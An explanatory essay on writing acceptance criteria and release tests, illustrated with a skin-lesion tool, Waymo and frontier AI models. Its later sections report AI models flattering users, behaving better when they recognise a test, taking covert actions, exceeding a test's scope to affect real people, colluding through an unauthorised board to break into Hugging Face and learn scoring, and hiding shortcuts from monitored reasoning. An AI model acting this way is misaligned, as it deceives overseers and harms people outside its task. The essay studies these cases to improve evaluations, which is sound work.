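In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's tests had not prevented the release.

The update had gone through several kinds of check:

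- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Experts who tried the model informally reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

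The experts did not specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so this written requirement had no acceptance criterion. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

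OpenAI had to choose between trusting the good test results and trusting the experts' vague doubts, and it released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests used those ratings too. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. If people reward flattery, training on ratings produces more of it, and the flattery then improves the model's A/B test results. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept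 sycophancy in check.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) repeats OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user might enjoy a flattering answer but a month later regret the decision it encouraged, and a rating given at the time cannot reflect that regret.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

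Pre-defined criteria can be combined with a rule that lets experts block a release for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand, but never approve one that fails the criteria. The main danger of late judgements is that they turn failures into passes. This rule cannot increase the number of false passes, though it may delay some good models.

A team can also write a criterion for at least part of the problem. It could take 500 factual questions that a model answers correctly and ask each one again after the user confidently states a wrong answer. If the model switches to the user's answer in 15 cases, the rate is 3%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.6%, so the model would meet a limit of 5%. This test would not detect whether the model encourages people to stop taking medication, which needs a separate test.

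### Capability thresholds

Testers cannot directly observe the most serious harms, because doing so would mean letting a model help with, for example, a real biological attack. Several developers have instead published safety policies that name dangerous capabilities in advance and state what safeguards a model needs if it has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons.

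Unlike most acceptance criteria, these capability thresholds require a model's ability to be below a set level, so the developer needs an upper confidence bound instead of a lower one. If a model fails all of 20 independent tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14%. Testers who give a model bad instructions or too little time will also underestimate what it can do, which makes it easier for the model to pass. The criterion should therefore specify how hard the testers must try.

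The Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a safe imitation of some central steps of an attack, with or without a model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The increase is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27. The difference is not statistically significant, but a developer that treated this result as a pass could be accepting a model that more than doubles the success rate.

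Even a large trial would not fully reproduce the real danger. The test overstates the risk if an attacker would fail at a step that the simulation omits, and understates it if the model helps mainly with the omitted steps.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human professionals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample, although it acknowledges that METR was open about the first problem. In June 2026, METR could not produce an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *the perilous state of frontier ai*. A safety policy needs a rule for missing results, because a developer could otherwise treat one as a pass.

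### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because capabilities could then improve faster than people can make them safe. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

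Five days later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A company can reasonably base a warning on a forecast, because safeguards take time to build and may come too late if it waits for proof. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a company's forecast, and a more optimistic company could postpone the decision on the same evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Readers need the old wording, the new wording and the date to tell whether a change made the requirement easier to meet.

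The evidence is also hard for outsiders to examine. METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers progress faster.

In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

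The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This matters more than their agreement with the conclusion, because a test that a dangerous model would also pass is weak evidence of safety. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities also becomes less reliable as models become more capable. The review was fairly light and relied on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

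In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field is not ready for routine audits of such claims because it has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Outside reviewers can still find weak arguments, as METR did, but they do not yet have an agreed test to apply.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure of general progress that doesn't depend on any list of uses. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

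loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A better model has a lower loss. One that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that they could inform shared safety standards. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

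The measure has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It can also reveal changes in the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

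Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. Kaplan, its chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but identified drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures in Kaplan's reply:

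| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the capability score pools results from many benchmarks using item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In a common version, a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply success depends on ability. The shared scale lets testers compare models evaluated on different benchmarks.

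An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which had the higher capability score. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% range 35% to 75%), so a limit might slow progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, particularly if a limit led them to put more effort into other methods.

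Comparing losses across companies is difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Testers could correct this by averaging over characters instead. Each company also measures loss on its own code, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared data set.

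They also show how a company could cheat. A model that assigned the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Average loss can also hide serious errors when no one is cheating. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, showed that a model copying a long sequence can make a mistake while its perplexity is nearly perfect. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1% once in 10,000 tokens and predicts the rest perfectly has an average loss of only about 0.0005.

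Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because slowing part of AI progress is better than slowing none of it, and because developers could improve the rule later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, which could lead to a sudden jump if somebody broke or relaxed the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their dispute suggests. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's objections are strong arguments against relying on loss alone, but a combined rule could avoid many of them. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders backed perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that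 they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if a company broke it. The proposal is not yet an acceptance criterion because it has no threshold.

### Benchmark answers in training data

A language model may already have seen a test's questions, because developers train it on a large part of the public internet. This form of leakage is called contamination, and the company using the model usually can't prevent it or even check for it. The skin-lesion company can divide its own photographs by patient, but it has no list of the texts used to train its letter-writing model.

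Bean and colleagues say that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Researchers who wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K found that models did significantly worse on the new ones, which probably indicates contamination. A model can also benefit from having seen part of an answer or a closely related question, so searching the training data for exact copies is not enough to rule out contamination.

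The usual remedies are to keep some questions secret, generate new ones for each test, and put a distinctive string of characters in the published files so developers can find and exclude them from training data. Testers can also compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. For the referral letters, the simplest precaution is to use unpublished notes that doctors wrote after the model's training ended.

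### Models that recognise a test

Secret questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%.

In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 5%. A larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

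OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained the model o3 to follow rules against covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they reported that such actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and they found that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

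Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a public report on the model's testing, found that the model's output included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. This figure counts only suspicions that appeared in the text, so the true rate may have been higher. When Anthropic suppressed activity inside the model that it associated with recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Suppressing this activity is a useful check on a good test result, but it depends on finding the right activity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still lists, as a limitation of its assessment, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

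A good test result is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Only improved training should also lead to better behaviour in real use, and repeating the same test cannot show which explanation is right.

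Developers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested by basing tests on real tasks from their own records, with personal details removed. A sudden difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in monitored use would also be a warning sign, if the monitoring is good enough to detect it.

### Attempts to learn how a test is scored

A model that learns how a test is scored may be able to score well without doing the task properly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks using software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

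METR investigated it in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident was mainly a security failure, but it also made the evaluation's results less reliable, because 1,200 agents that share information provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent cases. Testers therefore need to check that runs are separate and keep the scoring system out of the model's reach. They also need to record attempts to reach it, because a high score may be meaningless if the model has seen the scoring rules.

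Penalising visible signs of cheating can make cheating harder to detect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A criterion that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps that text more useful as evidence.

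## Deciding on release and retesting after changes

The skin-lesion company now runs its final test on 10,000 new photographs, with the dermatologist deciding the cases the tool leaves undecided. Few of the participating practices use older phones, so only ten of the 200 melanomas were photographed with one. The table gives a 95% lower confidence bound for each result and an upper bound calculated the same way.

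| Criterion | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity overall, at least 0.90 | 190 of 200 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Pass |
| Specificity overall, at least 0.70 | 7,056 of 9,800 | 0.71 | 0.73 | Pass |
| Sensitivity on recent phones, at least 0.85 | 182 of 190 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Pass |
| Sensitivity on older phones, at least 0.85 | 8 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.96 | Inconclusive |

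A result passes if its lower bound reaches the threshold. It fails if its upper bound is below the threshold, because a tool that met the requirement would rarely do so badly. If the tool had found only five of the ten melanomas on older phones, the upper bound would have been 0.78, a clear failure. A result is inconclusive if the threshold lies between the bounds.

A company can release the tool only if it passes. After a failure, the company has to improve the tool before testing it again, but after an inconclusive result it may only need to test the tool on more cases. If inconclusive results counted as passes, companies could get almost any tool approved by testing it on very few cases.

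The company could have foreseen this result. Even detecting all ten melanomas gives a lower bound of only 0.74, so a test with ten melanomas could not have met the criterion for older phones. As in the company's earlier test, the tool may have passed overall only because so few of the melanomas were photographed on older phones.

### Options for the older phones

The company can collect more cases. If the tool finds all of 19 new melanomas photographed on older phones, the lower bound on its sensitivity reaches 0.85. But a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.95 would find all 19 only 38% of the time. The same tool would pass a test with 59 melanomas and up to four misses 83% of the time. At one melanoma per 50 lesions, the larger test needs about 2,950 photographs from older phones.

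The test plan has to specify whether the new cases replace the first ten or are added to them. If the company adds them, the first two misses still count, and the tool must find all of the next 30 melanomas. If a team instead kept the first ten only when the tool had found them all, and otherwise started again with 19 new cases, the risk of a false pass would rise from about 5% to 8%.

The company can also limit the intended use to recent phones. Unlike deleting the older phones from the results, this changes the product, because the app has to refuse photographs from any phone that isn't on an approved list. The company must also check that the tool meets the overall criteria on recent phones alone. The lower bound for sensitivity on those phones is 0.93, which is above 0.90, but the company still needs to calculate the specificity.

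The company would sell the tool for any kind of phone on which it passes, so the company has to halve the allowed risk of a false pass to 2.5% for each kind. The lower bound for recent phones is then about 0.92, so the tool still passes on those phones.

Withholding the tool altogether avoids the harm it might cause but gives up its benefits. General practitioners working alone find about 80 of every 100 melanomas, and the tool finds about 96 on recent phones. Withholding it from everyone would make sense if the company had no reliable way to block older phones.

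The company decides to release the tool for recent phones only and collect the 59 melanomas from older phones. The release record lists the tested version, the approved phones, the four results and the person who made the decision. It marks the older-phone result as inconclusive so nobody later mistakes the missing approval for an oversight.

### Changing a threshold and recording a deviation

The company cannot turn the older-phone result into a pass by lowering the threshold now. Passing would require a threshold of 0.49 or less, which nobody would have chosen beforehand. If the company finds a mistake in a threshold, it should correct the threshold for the next test and leave the old result in the record.

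Deviations from the test plan are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose two of the ten missed melanomas were in damaged files that the tool could not open. The company should record what the plan required, what happened, who decided what to do and whether that person had already seen the results. It should also calculate the result with and without the damaged files. The tool found 190 of 198 melanomas if the files are excluded, and 190 of 200 if they count as misses. It passes either way, so the deviation does not affect the verdict. If the tool had passed only with the files excluded, the company would have needed a stronger reason for excluding them, or a new test.

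### Requiring every pass or weighing the results together

The skin-lesion tool has to meet every criterion. An outsider with the plan and the results can therefore check the decision. The main drawback of this rule is that a long list of criteria will often stop a good system. If a good system has a 95% chance of meeting each of 12 independent criteria, it has only a 54% chance of meeting them all.

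Reviewers can instead weigh all the results together, which lets them treat a narrow miss on a minor measure differently from a serious danger. But they can also use good results on some measures to excuse a bad one, and they make that judgement when the company may be eager to launch.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses this second approach. Its staff describe 12 criteria in Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*:

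| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found and reduced hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each engineering requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance | How the system handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
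| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and rates of success or violation on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
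| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks within set times |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new dangers in service and leads to action |

Some of these criteria concern how well the system drives. Process criteria, such as system safety and risk management, concern whether staff have done the safety work properly. They can reveal that nobody has analysed a hazard, which a good driving score might hide, but completing an analysis does not show that the car drives safely.

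Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. Three levels of staff share the decisions:

- The owner of each method recommends targets and reports on how the new release performed.
- A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports, proposes the targets and recommends whether to approve the release.
- A safety board approves both the targets and the release.

No criterion outweighs the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom means that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. They also argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the final judgement has to be partly qualitative.

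The safety board also decides how to release the system. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce it gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from an undetected fault but does not make each mile safer. If a fault caused one crash per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles would limit the expected number of crashes to 0.2.

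The paper gives no numerical targets, and a frequency limit in the high-severity criterion is written as "X%". Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore check whether the list of criteria is sensible, but not whether a release met its targets, how demanding those targets were or whether a good result outweighed a failure. All three levels of approval are inside the company, as is the team that checks the process.

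Waymo could keep its flexible approach and still make it easier to check. For example, it could give a regulator dated targets before each review and the results afterwards. It could also set a minimum standard for each serious danger and use judgement only for releases that met all of them.

### Waymo's record on the road

Crash data provide an outside check on these decisions, but only after release. According to Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

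*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, provides independent support. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers depended on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and other driverless car companies do not publish theirs.

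Waymo's record on freeways is much less reassuring. It paused freeway rides in May 2026. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone, according to a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Newsradio WOOD reported in *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) that freeway rides had resumed by 30 July.

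The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

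Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo's only fix was still to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

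The good average and the freeway failures are both real. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo says nobody crashed or was injured in the closed lanes. Even if all 11 incidents had led to injury crashes and Waymo had counted them, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. An average over so many miles barely changes because of a rare danger, even one that is serious for road workers.

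A better measure for this danger is the share of lane closures that the cars handle correctly. If the cars had encountered 1,000 closures, 11 incidents would mean a failure rate of 1.1%, but the published reports do not give the number of closures. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent closures without a failure. Waymo could create many of the closures in simulations and on roads closed to the public, provided they resembled real ones.

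Outsiders also cannot tell how Waymo decided to return to freeways in July. Its cars may have passed a test that did not resemble the closures they encountered in October, or reviewers may have judged a known weakness acceptable. These problems would need different fixes, and published targets and results would help outsiders distinguish between them.

To operate its cars in California, Waymo needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The company must tell the DMV the operating range it designed its cars for, and the DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk, according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To work as an acceptance criterion, this requirement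 will need to define "reliably" with a number.

### Which changes need a new test

A test result applies to one version of a system under particular conditions, so the result can go out of date if either changes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* names three kinds of change that require a new review: software updates that affect safety, new areas and new vehicle types. For the skin-lesion tool, the equivalents would be a retrained model or new cut-off, a new group of patients or clinics, and a new phone.

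Not every change needs a full test. If the company rewrites part of the app to make it faster, it can run both versions on the same 10,000 photographs. If every answer is identical, it has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of answers on similar photographs will change, so the old results still apply for practical purposes. But if the company changes the message from "do not refer" to "low risk", doctors may respond differently even though the model is the same, so the company should repeat the test with doctors.

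A fix also needs a test of the problem it is meant to solve. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo could have required, for instance, 299 independent encounters with stopped school buses without a violation, which would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%.

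### Predetermined change control plans

Companies can also set the criteria for future versions before they build them. In the United States, a maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

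- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and install updates.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance is not binding, and a company can propose another approach.

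If the skin-lesion company sold its tool in the United States, its plan could include retraining the tool on more photographs from older phones and then approving it for those phones. The protocol would require a test on photographs of 59 new melanomas taken with older phones, with no more than four misses. It would also require repeating the tests on recent phones, because retraining could make the tool worse on them. The plan would not cover using the tool on children, so the company would need to go back to FDA for that.

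Such a plan usefully commits the company to its criteria before it has a new version to defend. But FDA does not examine each planned update before release, so the company itself decides whether the update has passed. Clear criteria are therefore particularly important, because a criterion like "performance remains acceptable" would let the company approve almost anything.

The plan also has to prevent a series of small declines. If each update is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 96% to 86%. Each new version should therefore meet a fixed threshold as well as match its predecessor. The company also needs fresh test cases for each update.

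The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### Monitoring limits that trigger a new test

A system can also need retesting when nobody has changed it, for example because of input drift. The company should decide in advance which monitoring results will trigger a retest. Besides the alarm for "undecided" answers, it needs one for missed melanomas, which means following up some of the patients the tool did not refer.

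Suppose this follow-up gives the company a representative sample of 40 confirmed melanomas each quarter. At 95% sensitivity, the company should expect two misses per quarter. The table compares two possible limits.

| Misses that trigger a new test | False alarms if sensitivity is still 95% | Chance of an alarm each quarter if sensitivity falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | About one every 5 years | 74% |
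| 6 or more | About one every 18 years | 57% |

The lower limit is probably better here, because an unnecessary test every few years is much less harmful than missing melanomas for a long time. Neither limit would reliably detect a small decline in a single quarter, so the company should also look at results over several quarters.

Some events are serious enough to require action without statistical evidence. Under its field safety criterion, Waymo can suspend its service partly or completely. California's DMV can impose limits on fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Developers of general-purpose models may have to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold.

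The monitoring plan must also specify what happens while the new test is running, since collecting enough melanomas could take months. The skin-lesion company could have a dermatologist read every photograph that the tool would not refer. If it can't find enough dermatologists, it should suspend the tool until the test is complete.
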